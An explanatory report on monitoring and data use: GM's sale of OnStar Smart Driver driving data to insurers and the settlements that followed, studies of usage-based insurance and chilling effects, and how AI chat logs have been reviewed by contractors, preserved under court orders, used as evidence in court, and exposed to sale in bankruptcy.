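Insurers' programmes add a financial incentive, so their effect is a separate question. The largest test of compulsory recording comes from American trucking, where most long-distance truckers have had to use an electronic logging device since December 2017. The device connects to the engine and automatically records driving hours. It replaced paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. The requirement was meant to enforce existing limits on working hours and so reduce crashes by tired drivers.

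*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small trucking companies, many of which had to install the devices, with large ones that mostly already had them. Violations of the hours rules fell sharply, especially among small companies, but small companies' crashes did not fall relative to large companies'. Drivers at the small companies also appear to have committed more unsafe driving offences, such as speeding. The researchers attribute this to drivers trying to cover the same distance in less time because they could no longer hide extra hours.

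This was not a randomised trial, so small and large companies might have diverged for other reasons. Crashes are also rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement, and the number of speeding offences depends partly on how many trucks the police stop. But the pattern makes sense, because the devices made drivers obey the rules on hours by recording them, while many drivers were still paid by the mile and so had a reason to drive fast.

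## What happened when carmakers shared driving data with insurers?

General Motors (GM) recorded how millions of its customers drove and sold the records to data brokers, which supplied them to insurers. Some drivers then faced higher premiums or lost their cover, and many had not known that GM was recording them. GM ended the programme, OnStar Smart Driver, within months of the press exposing it. Insurers that openly ask drivers for similar data have had better results. In one large study, drivers who volunteered became 30% safer while the insurer monitored them.

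The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, accused GM of unfair and deceptive practices, and its *Complaint* is the fullest account of Smart Driver. GM settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them.

### What the cars recorded

GM launched OnStar in 1996 to connect drivers with an operator who could send help in an emergency. From the 2015 model year, GM fitted cars with a new OnStar module and a 4G connection, which let it collect far more data. As soon as the driver turned on the ignition, the module started running small programs that GM called "tasks", two of which the FTC describes.

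| | Location task | Smart Driver task |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | Eventually about nine million | Cars enrolled in Smart Driver |
| Data recorded | Position, speed, heading and time, every three seconds | Hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds over 80 mph and seat-belt use, with the time and place of each event |
| When the car sent it | During the trip | After the driver turned off the ignition |
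| Buyers | The data company Wejo, then the consultancy Jacobs | The data brokers Verisk and LexisNexis, as well as Wejo and Jacobs |
| Main uses | Transport planning, outdoor advertising, choosing shop sites | Reports for insurers |

According to the complaint, the insurers' information came from lists of driving events, while the records of a car's location every three seconds went to Wejo and Jacobs, which licensed them to other companies with GM's approval. News reports have tended to merge the two kinds of data, which gives the impression that insurers could track cars that closely.

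The location data was more revealing, though. An hour's drive produced 1,200 positions, whereas a crash recorder built to the newest US standard saves 201 readings of each kind, and only if there is a crash. GM's contracts called for coordinates to six decimal places, or about 11 centimetres, although a car's satellite receiver is rarely that accurate. Still, the data was good enough to follow one car circling a hospital's parking garage. A month of another driver's data showed when they travelled between home and work.

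Some models from 2019 onwards had a setting that hid the car's location. GM left it off by default and did little to publicise it.

### How GM enrolled drivers

GM tried to sign customers up at the dealership, just after they had bought or leased a car. The process had three screens:

1. The first contained the OnStar terms and GM's privacy statement. Customers who tried to decline saw a warning that they would lose all services, including automatic crash response.
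2. The second offered Smart Driver together with alerts about matters such as tyre pressure, oil changes and theft. It had a single choice between "I Accept" and "I Decline", so nobody could get the alerts without Smart Driver.
3. The third summarised what the customer had chosen. It listed the notifications but left out Smart Driver.

GM did not state on any of the screens that it would sell the data. It presented Smart Driver as a way for people to assess their own driving, and by late 2023 it was awarding them badges and tracking their "streaks". GM also gave dealers an inaccurate description of the feature, telling them to call it one of several notifications that help customers maintain their cars.

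A *New York Times* reporter discovered that this process had enrolled her and her husband, although neither remembered seeing the second screen. Some customers may never have seen it. Walford (2026) reports in *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data* that Michigan's attorney general alleged dealership staff often accepted the terms on customers' behalf without telling them. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition*, from a separate lawsuit, alleges that GM rewarded staff for enrolling customers, often with commissions.

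Checking their enrollment later did not always help drivers. According to the states' allegations in Walford's report, the OnStar app wrongly showed more than 370,000 drivers as not enrolled, and GM kept selling their data.

Customers who read GM's 2018 privacy statement could have been more misled than those who didn't. It mentioned insurers only as companies that might receive data if the customer had chosen their service or authorised them to ask for it. A customer who read the whole document would reasonably have concluded that no insurer would see their data without their permission.

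### From hard braking to an insurance quote

Verisk agreed to take GM's data in December 2016, and LexisNexis followed in August 2019. Both are consumer reporting agencies, companies that compile reports on individuals for businesses such as insurers and lenders. GM gave both companies customers' names, addresses, vehicle identification numbers and driving events. Verisk also received mileage, while LexisNexis received email addresses, seat-belt use and the precise location of events.

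The Texas petition describes how this information reached insurers. GM's contracts required the companies that bought the data to build a database called a "telematics exchange" and calculate a driving score for each customer. GM had developed the risk factors, which included speeding, harsh braking, sharp turns, late-night driving and unfastened seat belts. Insurers paid for a licence to look up the scores. GM received lump sums, a royalty on the insurers' licences, and guaranteed annual payments if it supplied data from enough newly sold cars. It therefore had a financial interest in enrolling as many car buyers as possible.

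The brokers' reports typically covered six months of driving, and those from LexisNexis listed every event with its date and time. Many drivers first learned of the reports from an adverse action notice, which an insurer sends when it refuses or cancels cover, or raises the price, because of something in a consumer report.

Volvoikar (2026) gives the example of Temeika Clay, whose premium rose by 80% after GM shared 603 records of her driving. We can't tell how much of the increase was due to the records, because insurers also raise prices for reasons unrelated to the individual driver.

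GM seems to have earned little from sharing the data. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) puts its income from Verisk and LexisNexis at about $20 million nationwide between 2020 and 2024. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports the states' figure of nearly 10.3 million affected drivers, so GM would have earned about $2 per driver, not counting whatever Wejo and Jacobs paid. Texas counts more than 14 million vehicles, which would lower the average.

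### How the programme ended

*Caught secretly selling car owners' driving data* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that the *New York Times* exposed the practice in March 2024. GM stopped sending data to Verisk and LexisNexis on 20 March. In April it announced that it was ending Smart Driver, but did not disclose that Jacobs had continued to receive the programme's data until 5 April. It closed Smart Driver completely on 26 June. California's privacy agency had been in contact with GM and other carmakers since 2023, but GM was still selling the data when the newspaper published its report.

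Texas sued GM in August 2024. Claims Journal's *Texas Sues GM for Allegedly Violating Drivers’ Privacy* (2024) reports that the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, accused the company of making customers believe that enrolment was mandatory.

The FTC announced a proposed settlement with GM in January 2025. It issued the final version, its *Decision and Order*, on 13 January 2026 and made it public the next day. For five years, GM may not give driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies, even if the driver agrees. For 20 years, it generally needs a driver's express consent to collect, use or share such data, and it must ask separately for each unrelated feature. It must explain what it collects, why and for whom, outside its privacy policy. It also can't make the car work less well for people who refuse, unless the affected feature technically depends on the data.

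The order's exceptions preserve much of the data's value as evidence. GM may still use driving data without consent to investigate possible defects, carry out recalls, help emergency services and defend itself against product-liability claims. Before giving data to outsiders for research, it must remove anything that could identify the driver.

GM paid no fine under the order. The FTC explained in its replies to public comments, *In the Matter of General Motors LLC et al* (2026), that the Supreme Court's ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* prevented it from obtaining money for the drivers. Future violations could cost GM up to $51,744 each, according to the FTC's announcement of the proposed order.

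Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for the consumer-data industry, wanted the FTC to drop the five-year ban. The insurers' association said it would limit competition and burden smaller companies. The FTC replied that drivers could still send their data directly to an insurer through a phone app or a device in the car. That works for drivers who want a discount, but less well for a small insurer that can't afford its own monitoring programme and had been able to buy the data from a broker.

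California announced a $12.75 million settlement with GM in May 2026, subject to court approval. A coalition of 36 attorneys general announced another for $220 million on 29 October, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*. The two settlements total nearly 12 times what GM reportedly earned from Verisk and LexisNexis. The $220 million goes to the states. New York, where more than 700,000 drivers were enrolled, will get over $12 million, according to Weiss (2026), in *General Motors sold Smart Drive data, will pay New York millions*. That is about $17 per enrolled driver.

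The October settlement also requires GM to train and oversee its dealerships. This fills a gap in the FTC's order, which binds only GM. The FTC had assured the car dealers' association that dealers would not be liable under the order, even though many of the disputed enrolments took place at dealerships. GM told Weiss that the agreement concerned a product it had already ended and that it reinforced steps GM had taken to strengthen privacy.

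The 2024 newspaper reports on driving data covered other carmakers besides GM, according to the California attorney general. ConsumerAffairs' *General Motors, OnStar sold consumer data without consent* reports that Texas and two consumer law firms have sued the insurer Allstate, alleging that it used an app to track how people drove. A phone can detect speed and hard braking about as easily as a car can, so restricting only carmakers would leave insurers with another source of driving data.

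### When drivers choose to be monitored

Usage-based insurance is much older than Smart Driver. GM began working with insurers on it in 2005, according to the Texas petition. In those early schemes, customers installed a device from the insurer and could earn a discount by driving well. Many insurers now use a phone app or the car's own connection. Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* reports that drivers the insurer considers safe may save as much as 30% or 40%, while those it considers risky may save nothing.

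Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied the first major programme of this kind in the United States. They matched one insurer's records on more than a million drivers with competitors' prices. Drivers who volunteered were already safer than those who didn't, as one would expect if people join when they think they'll get a good score. Their accident risk then fell by 30% while the insurer was monitoring them.

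The 30% is the change in the volunteers' own driving while they were monitored. It excludes differences that existed before anyone installed the device, which an insurer would wrongly credit to the device if it simply compared monitored and unmonitored customers. The figure does not show whether people kept up their better habits after monitoring ended, and drivers who would never volunteer might respond differently.

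The result fits Bell and colleagues' trial of commercial drivers, in which recording had much less effect alone than with coaching from a supervisor. The insurer's volunteers had no supervisor, but they knew about the recording and knew that careful driving could save them money.

The volunteers' premiums fell and the company's profits rose, according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the study. Jin and Vasserman also estimate large gains in overall welfare. Those estimates depend on an economic model of how customers choose and how insurers set prices, so they are less certain than the change in driving.

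Even so, Jin and Vasserman found that many drivers were reluctant to join, which held down enrolment and forced the insurer to offer large discounts. Low enrolment also protected the people who stayed out. If nearly every safe driver joined, an insurer could infer that the rest were risky and raise their prices. More of them would then join to escape the increase, until refusing to share data became almost as expensive as having a bad score. Economists call this unravelling. Jin and Vasserman found that it had not happened, because too few people joined. A more popular programme could pressure people who value their privacy to join, even if joining remained voluntary.

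The study also suggests that the way GM's data reached insurers would have hurt drivers even if they had known about it. The insurer in the study kept its monitoring data private, so it could profit from knowing its customers better than its competitors did, and this made the discounts worth offering. Jin and Vasserman calculate that if the insurer had to make the data public, it would monitor less and consumers would be worse off. A broker that licenses scores to many insurers may have a similar effect, because an insurer has little reason to offer drivers discounts for data it can buy elsewhere.

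### Secrecy, secondary use and pricing

GM's Smart Driver program may have harmed drivers in several ways, which need different remedies. These harms are easier to tell apart in California, where the law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians without their knowledge, but the state's investigation found that the sales had not raised premiums there.

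| | Did drivers know? | Did the data serve a new purpose? | Could driving affect the premium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Driver in most states | Many did not | Yes | Yes |
| Smart Driver in California | Many did not | Yes | No |
| An insurer's voluntary programme | Yes | No | Yes |

Secrecy caused the most obvious harm. Drivers who didn't know about the reports could not correct mistakes in them or choose a different insurer. The brokers linked events to people through the vehicle identification number, so a daughter's late-night trips could have appeared in her mother's report without either of them finding out. Secrecy probably also prevented most of the safety benefit. Smart Driver gave feedback to drivers who looked at the app, and this may have improved some people's driving, but they had no idea that their insurance depended on how they drove.

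Secondary use would be a problem even with better disclosure. A driver may be happy for OnStar to know where the car is so that an ambulance can find it, but object to an advertising company studying the same trips. According to the FTC, customers who wanted automatic crash response had to accept all of OnStar's terms. A clearer notice would have told them what they were giving up, but they still could not have chosen crash response alone. The FTC's order addresses this by requiring separate consent. California's case also relied on a rule that bars companies from keeping data they have finished with and then using it for something else.

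It is harder to say that accurate pricing harms drivers as a group. If people who often exceed 80 mph pay more, people who don't can pay less, and everyone has a reason to slow down. California's ban protects fast drivers from higher premiums but presumably also denies careful ones a discount. One reasonable objection is that a nurse on night shifts can't choose when to drive home. The scores may also be inaccurate, since a record of hard braking looks the same whether the driver was following too closely or had just avoided a child. But these are objections to particular risk factors, and insurers and regulators can debate them openly if they know which factors a score contains.

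The FTC appears to take a similar view. Its ban on sharing with consumer reporting agencies ends after five years, and GM may then resume sharing if drivers expressly consent. The FTC also pointed to voluntary insurance programmes as an acceptable alternative. It objected to how GM obtained and sold the data, and did not try to stop insurers from pricing by driving behaviour.

### Did the sale destroy trust?

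Some customers were angry. One told GM, "You guys are affecting our bottom line." Another said of Smart Driver, "Had I been aware of it, I definitely would not have selected it." But people who phone a company to complain are not a representative sample, so we can't infer from their complaints whether millions of other owners lost trust in GM, or in connected cars generally.

Other signs of public feeling are weak too. The FTC received only seven comments on its proposed order, three of them from trade associations. Hetzner considered the damage to GM's reputation debatable, arguing that Americans are known for being relaxed about their data. That is only an impression, and it fits poorly with the large discounts drivers wanted before they would let an insurer monitor them.

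That reluctance also predates the scandal, since Jin and Vasserman published their study in 2021. If few drivers agree to monitoring today, GM isn't necessarily the reason. Smart Driver's enrolment figures can't show whether the scandal made drivers more reluctant, because before March 2024 they included many people who didn't know they had joined, and three months later the programme no longer existed.

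A better test would compare GM owners with owners of makes that did not sell driving data, before and after GM's sales became public. Surveys could measure owners' attitudes, but their choices would be more informative, particularly if some had given up automatic crash response to avoid being tracked. Those owners would be less safe as a result of data sales that earned GM about $2 a driver.

Since about mid-July 2026, the FTC's order has required GM to ask drivers for separate, clearly explained consent, and GM must keep a record of each consent it relies on. Those records could help show how many drivers agree when they understand what they are agreeing to, but the order does not require GM to publish them.

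## Have AI logs been used in ways users did not expect?

AI companies and courts have used people's chats in ways many users did not expect, although the companies' published terms usually allowed it. OpenAI pays contractors to read real conversations, and it has had to give 20 million chats to newspapers that are suing it. However, there seems to be no documented case of a chatbot log raising someone's insurance premium.

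### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a September investigation for the news site 404 Media, used leaked documents and real prompts to show that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI wants to use the ratings to make ChatGPT less flattering and stop it talking as if it were human.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which relays more of the investigation, describes reviewers checking whether a reply answers the question and looking for emojis, a condescending tone or invented personal experience. One reviewer called the job "very rote", though it reportedly pays more than $50 an hour. The project is separate from the safety teams that look for threats and self-harm, so a contractor may read about someone's divorce just to judge the tone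 of the reply.

Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the chats through Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI warns on its page about the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Reviewers can also see a summary of the user's "memories", which ChatGPT builds from earlier chats. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. A question about a rash doesn't identify anyone on its own, but a reviewer might work out who asked it if the summary shows that the user teaches the harp in a small Welsh town.

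404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before the story was published, but later pointed to a help page. Christakis's February comparison shows that the company had already disclosed human review in general terms.

Even the December version of OpenAI's help page on consumer data doesn't say how many contractors have access, or that a reviewer may see a summary of other chats. It describes the OpenAI staff with access only as "a limited number". One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. This is a guess, but it is plausible because few people read help pages.

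European law may require more. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient couldn't identify them. Removing names would therefore not excuse OpenAI from telling European users about the contractors. The ruling doesn't settle whether a help page is enough notice.

In mid-September, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review chats without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Another proposed class action, filed in October, alleges that OpenAI trained models on sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*). No court has ruled on either claim.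 The outcome may depend heavily on whether leaving the training setting on counts as consent, since it is on by default.

Like OpenAI, other AI companies use human reviewers. Anthropic told 404 Media that it does so for users whose settings allow it, after removing account identifiers. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may see some.

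A user who deletes an old chat after learning about Project Lily may be too late, because OpenAI's deletion rule exempts chats that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly over ChatGPT answers that they say reproduce their articles. On 13 May 2025, a judge in the case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that might be relevant. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted that the order covered even temporary chats, as well as API outputs that OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

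TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* reports that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not Enterprise, so large business customers kept a protection that individuals lost. OpenAI stored the preserved chats separately and let only a small legal and security team access them. It opposed the order and later wrote that it had "restored your right to remove them".

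OpenAI's deletion policy has an exception for legal duties, but someone reading it would probably think of their own legal troubles, not a dispute between a newspaper and a software company. While the court order lasted, a user could delete a conversation about an affair and see it disappear from the screen, but could not delete OpenAI's copy.

The newspapers also wanted to read chats, and by OpenAI's account they first asked for 1.4 billion. Lee (2026), a lawyer at Jones Walker, points out that OpenAI itself proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised logs. It then wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the news organisations. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, magistrate judge Ona Wang rejected that plan and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

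There is a reasonable case for wanting all of the chats. ChatGPT could reproduce an article without naming the newspaper, and a search for the newspaper's name would miss it. And nobody could estimate how common copying is from only the suspicious chats.

Wang issued the order on 7 November 2025 and refused to reconsider it in December. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that the judge found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given that the chats were de-identified and a protective order restricted their use. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

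OpenAI holds tens of billions of these logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), so any one chat was very unlikely to be in the sample. But the sample still included 20 million conversations, nearly all presumably typed by people with no connection to the lawsuit. Automated redaction is likely to leave names in some of them, as OpenAI concedes about Privacy Filter.

OpenAI called the demand an invasion of users' privacy. As a defendant, it also had an interest in keeping evidence from the other side. It objected to outsiders reading de-identified chats, but it pays outsiders to do that in Project Lily. One difference is that OpenAI chooses its contractors and can set rules for them, whereas the newspapers' lawyers answer to the court.

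### When a user's own chats become evidence

The newspapers in the copyright case want to see what ChatGPT wrote, while lawyers and police in other cases want to see what users typed. In July 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned a podcaster that a lawsuit could force the company to produce people's most sensitive chats. Smith (2025) quotes him calling this "very screwed up" in *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*.

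A Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The actual number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in lawsuits and investigations never becomes public. Some chats do become widely known, including those of the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

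One of the 12 cases involved a teenager, R.K.C., who had sued four social-media companies, alleging that their platforms contributed to addiction and mental-health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained the boy's ChatGPT history. In one chat, he had asked what his father meant by asking what would make him happy if a million-dollar settlement didn't. R.K.C. settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. A partner at his law firm said the chats had not affected the outcome.

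Investigators can sometimes get a user's AI conversations without the company's copy. When the FBI arrested Benjamin Heppner, a financier accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. He had been using Claude to work out his defence. The FBI would have had these documents even if Anthropic had deleted every chat immediately.

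Heppner's lawyers argued that two legal protections covered the documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit, though the other side can sometimes obtain it by showing a substantial need. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both arguments in February 2026. He wrote in a memorandum from the Southern District of New York (2026) that this appeared to be the first ruling on the question in the country.

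The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant's Own AI Legal Research Isn't Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Rakoff's reasoning. He considered the fact that Claude is not a lawyer enough to defeat the claim of privilege. He also found that the chats had never been confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collects their inputs, trains on them and may disclose them to third parties, including regulators. The work product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff suggested, Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent.

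A privacy policy that frankly describes what a company may do with chats protects users by informing them, but it can also weaken their claim in court that the chats were confidential. Rakoff did not need to rely on confidentiality to decide the case, however, and other judges have been more generous to users.

| Case | Who used the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner* (federal, New York) | A defendant, without his lawyers' direction | Chats not protected |
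| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (federal, Michigan) | A claimant without a lawyer | Protected as work product |
| *Morgan v. V2X* (federal, Colorado) | A litigant without a lawyer | Protected as work product |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive* (Texas) | The head of a company that had lawyers | Chats protected, but not the case documents shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward* (New York state) | A defendant without a lawyer | Protected; subpoena to the AI provider blocked |

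The court in *Warner* reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so typing something into one does not disclose it to an opponent, as Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* explains. This conflicts with *Heppner* less than it seems to, because most of the people who won protection were representing themselves, and their preparation was also the work of the person arguing the case. *Tate Group* is the clearest exception, which Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) attributes to a Texas rule that covers material prepared by the party as well as by a lawyer.

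The provider's terms still matter. Spencer Fane expects people who use a consumer chatbot's default settings to have a harder time claiming confidentiality than those whose contracts forbid training. According to Mondaq, the judge in *Morgan* barred the parties from entering confidential material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibited it from training on or disclosing the material and required it to let users delete the material. An ordinary ChatGPT or Claude account with training left on would not meet these conditions.

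Expert witnesses get less protection because the other side is entitled to test their methods. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a federal judge's ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions. The problem in this case was that nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts.

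### Advertising data

OpenAI promises not to share conversations with advertisers, but its privacy policy allows it to receive information from advertisers, such as what a person bought from them, to measure how well its advertisements work on users of the Free and Go plans. The European version of the policy also allows OpenAI to use this information to show those users more relevant advertisements.

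Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about knee pain, sees an advertisement for running shoes and buys a pair. The shop could tell OpenAI about the purchase without seeing the chat. Most users know that OpenAI has what they type, but fewer would expect it to learn what they buy elsewhere.

The policies state only what OpenAI allows itself to do, not how often advertisers send this information or whether OpenAI keeps its promise about conversations. To check that promise, outsiders would have to record the traffic that leaves a chatbot's website and apps, including anything sent by other companies' tracking code.

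### The sale of Character.AI

Even if a company keeps its promises about data, it can go bankrupt, and its users' chats may then be put up for sale. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

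In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said the service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. That exception depends on Character.AI knowing who is under 18, so it may not protect minors who gave a false date of birth.

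People who confided in an AI companion for years had at most chosen to trust the company that ran it, but an auction can give their conversations to the highest bidder. A sale like this need not breach a company's terms, since policies such as OpenAI's allow for it, and nobody has shown that the buyer plans to misuse the chats.

### Did Anthropic draw on scientists' chats?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

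Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. Taken literally, the first claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy of training on consumer chats by default, so it may refer only to the model or the accounts involved.

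The similarity alone doesn't show that the chats influenced the discovery. Two groups searching the same public databases could find the same thing independently, as often happens in science. Records of which staff opened which transcripts could help test Anthropic's claim about its biology team. Establishing whether a model had absorbed an idea in training would be much harder. Even if Anthropic is right on both counts, scientists with unpublished results now have a reason to hesitate before discussing them with an AI company's model.

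### Is there an equivalent of the GM case?

General Motors sold records of how people drove, and insurers used them to set prices, often without the drivers' knowledge. None of the cases above combines the sale of records, their use in setting prices, and people's lack of knowledge about it.

R.K.C.'s lawsuit comes closest to the financial effect, because a damaging chat can reduce what a claimant wins. But his lawyers knew that the other side had the chats, so they could argue about what the chats meant. Drivers had no such chance before GM's data reached their insurers. People can also lose a service because of their chat logs, as when OpenAI or Anthropic bans an account. A ban is serious for someone who relies on the account for work, but the companies openly keep the logs partly to enforce their rules.

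The AI companies also disclosed more than GM, whose privacy statement misled drivers about insurers. Anyone who read ChatGPT's help page would at least have learned that people might read users' chats.

The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, since GM sold driving data for years before the press exposed it. Low profits would not necessarily deter a company from selling data either, since they did not deter GM.

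Many drivers found out only from notices insurers had to send. A company that uses its own chat logs may not have to send one. A shop could see in its chatbot's logs that a customer needs a wedding dress by Saturday and quote a higher price, and the customer might never find out why.

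## Does being logged deter honest use?

Being logged probably deters honest use a little, on average, but there is hardly any direct evidence about chatbots. Reminding people that organisations collect their data makes them slightly less willing to search, share opinions and disclose personal facts online. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies whether AI chats are monitored and then measures what people ask.

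### How a chilling effect would work

Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, set out the usual theory. Dataveillance is the continuous, automated collection and analysis of people's digital traces. First, something makes people notice data collection, such as a news story about a leak or an advertisement that seems too well targeted. They feel watched and start to expect bad consequences, even if they can't say what. This makes them less keen on the activity, especially if it is sensitive, and they hold back. For example, someone might read about the Florida arrest, imagine a stranger reading their own chats, and decide not to ask Claude about their drinking.

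People have no reason to hold back if they don't know their use is logged, or if they know but expect no harm. Many chatbot users may not know. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 American users and found that they knew little about privacy policies and seldom read them, though the researchers recruited partly among friends and colleagues.

Strycharz and Segijn (2024) point out in *Chilling Effects as a Result of Corporate Surveillance in Digital Communication* that people can hold back by giving up an activity or by changing how they do it. Someone who drinks while taking medication might not ask a chatbot about it, or might ask on behalf of "a friend". A count of missing questions would overlook the second case, even though the answer may be worse because the chatbot doesn't know whose medication to ask about.

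Users sometimes lose nothing by holding back information. People in Gumusel and colleagues' survey were especially wary of sharing credit card and social security numbers, which a chatbot almost never needs. To show that logging deters honest use, researchers would have to find that it made people withhold something lawful that they would have benefited from sharing.

### A six-week experiment in Switzerland

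The most rigorous test of the theory concerns online life in general. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) recruited 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland and told them the study was about online news. Every three days for six weeks, participants received a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, they had a 70% chance of getting versions of the two that mentioned data collection. On one occasion, the ordinary article covered new abortion bans in US states, while the other version described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear of how their data might be used. Each participant received both kinds of article, so the researchers could compare people with themselves.

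| Activity | What the researchers recorded | Effect of a reminder on the same person | People with more reminders overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | Stated comfort, from 1 to 5 | Down 0.17 points | No significant difference |
| Searching for information | Whether they felt comfortable searching and pasted a link | Odds down 13% | Less comfortable |
| Disclosing personal information | Whether they answered a personal question | Odds down 23% | No significant difference |

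These effects are small. An even chance of doing the search would drop to about 47%, and a 90% chance of answering the personal question would drop to about 87%. The opinion result measures only stated comfort. The other two are closer to actual behavior, because participants had to find a link or reveal a fact, but they don't show what people do outside a study.

The reminders also hardly changed how watched people felt. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.77 after an article that mentioned data collection and 3.69 after one that didn't. Most participants evidently felt watched already, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder. The effect of being logged, compared with not being logged at all, could be much larger. On the other hand, the researchers left out two of the 19 topics because the reminder had not made people feel more watched in those cases, which may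 make the results look slightly stronger than they would across all topics.

The 70% rule gave most people a similar number of reminders, typically around 13. With so little variation, the table's last column is weak evidence that the reactions soon wear off. For opinions, comfort was an estimated 0.42 points lower for someone who got only reminders than for someone who got none. This difference is bigger than the effect of a single reminder, but too uncertain to count as a finding. The study therefore doesn't settle whether small reactions add up.

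Over the six weeks, comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points in total, more than a single reminder lowered it, though comfort with disclosing personal information fell. Participants varied widely, and a few became more open after a reminder, perhaps out of defiance. In later focus groups with 33 participants, some said they had held back less in the study than they do in everyday life because they trusted the university.

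### After the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The leaks let researchers compare what people looked up before and after a sudden reminder that they might be watched.

Festic and colleagues summarise two studies of online behaviour after Edward Snowden's 2013 surveillance revelations. Penney (2016) found that traffic fell significantly to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles, which had more than 81 million page views between them. Marthews and Tucker (2017) studied Google searches in 41 countries and found a significant fall in those that might embarrass someone or interest a government. More recent work by Penney and colleagues found a similar drop in views of Wikipedia articles related to period-tracking apps after the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling.

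These studies have an advantage over the Swiss experiment because they measure what people did, and the people didn't know they were in a study. But exposure to the Snowden leaks wasn't randomly assigned, so something else could have caused the change. For example, the articles Penney studied were about terrorism, and interest in terrorism may have been unusually high after the Boston Marathon bombing that April. If so, it would have fallen anyway. Marthews and Tucker partly address this problem by including neutral search terms, which a general change in Google use should also have affected.

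Another objection is that some people may have taken their questions elsewhere. Rosso and colleagues (2020) found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, jumped in the same month. A reader who looks up the same thing on a different site loses very little. Neither page views nor search totals show how many people switched sites and how many gave up.

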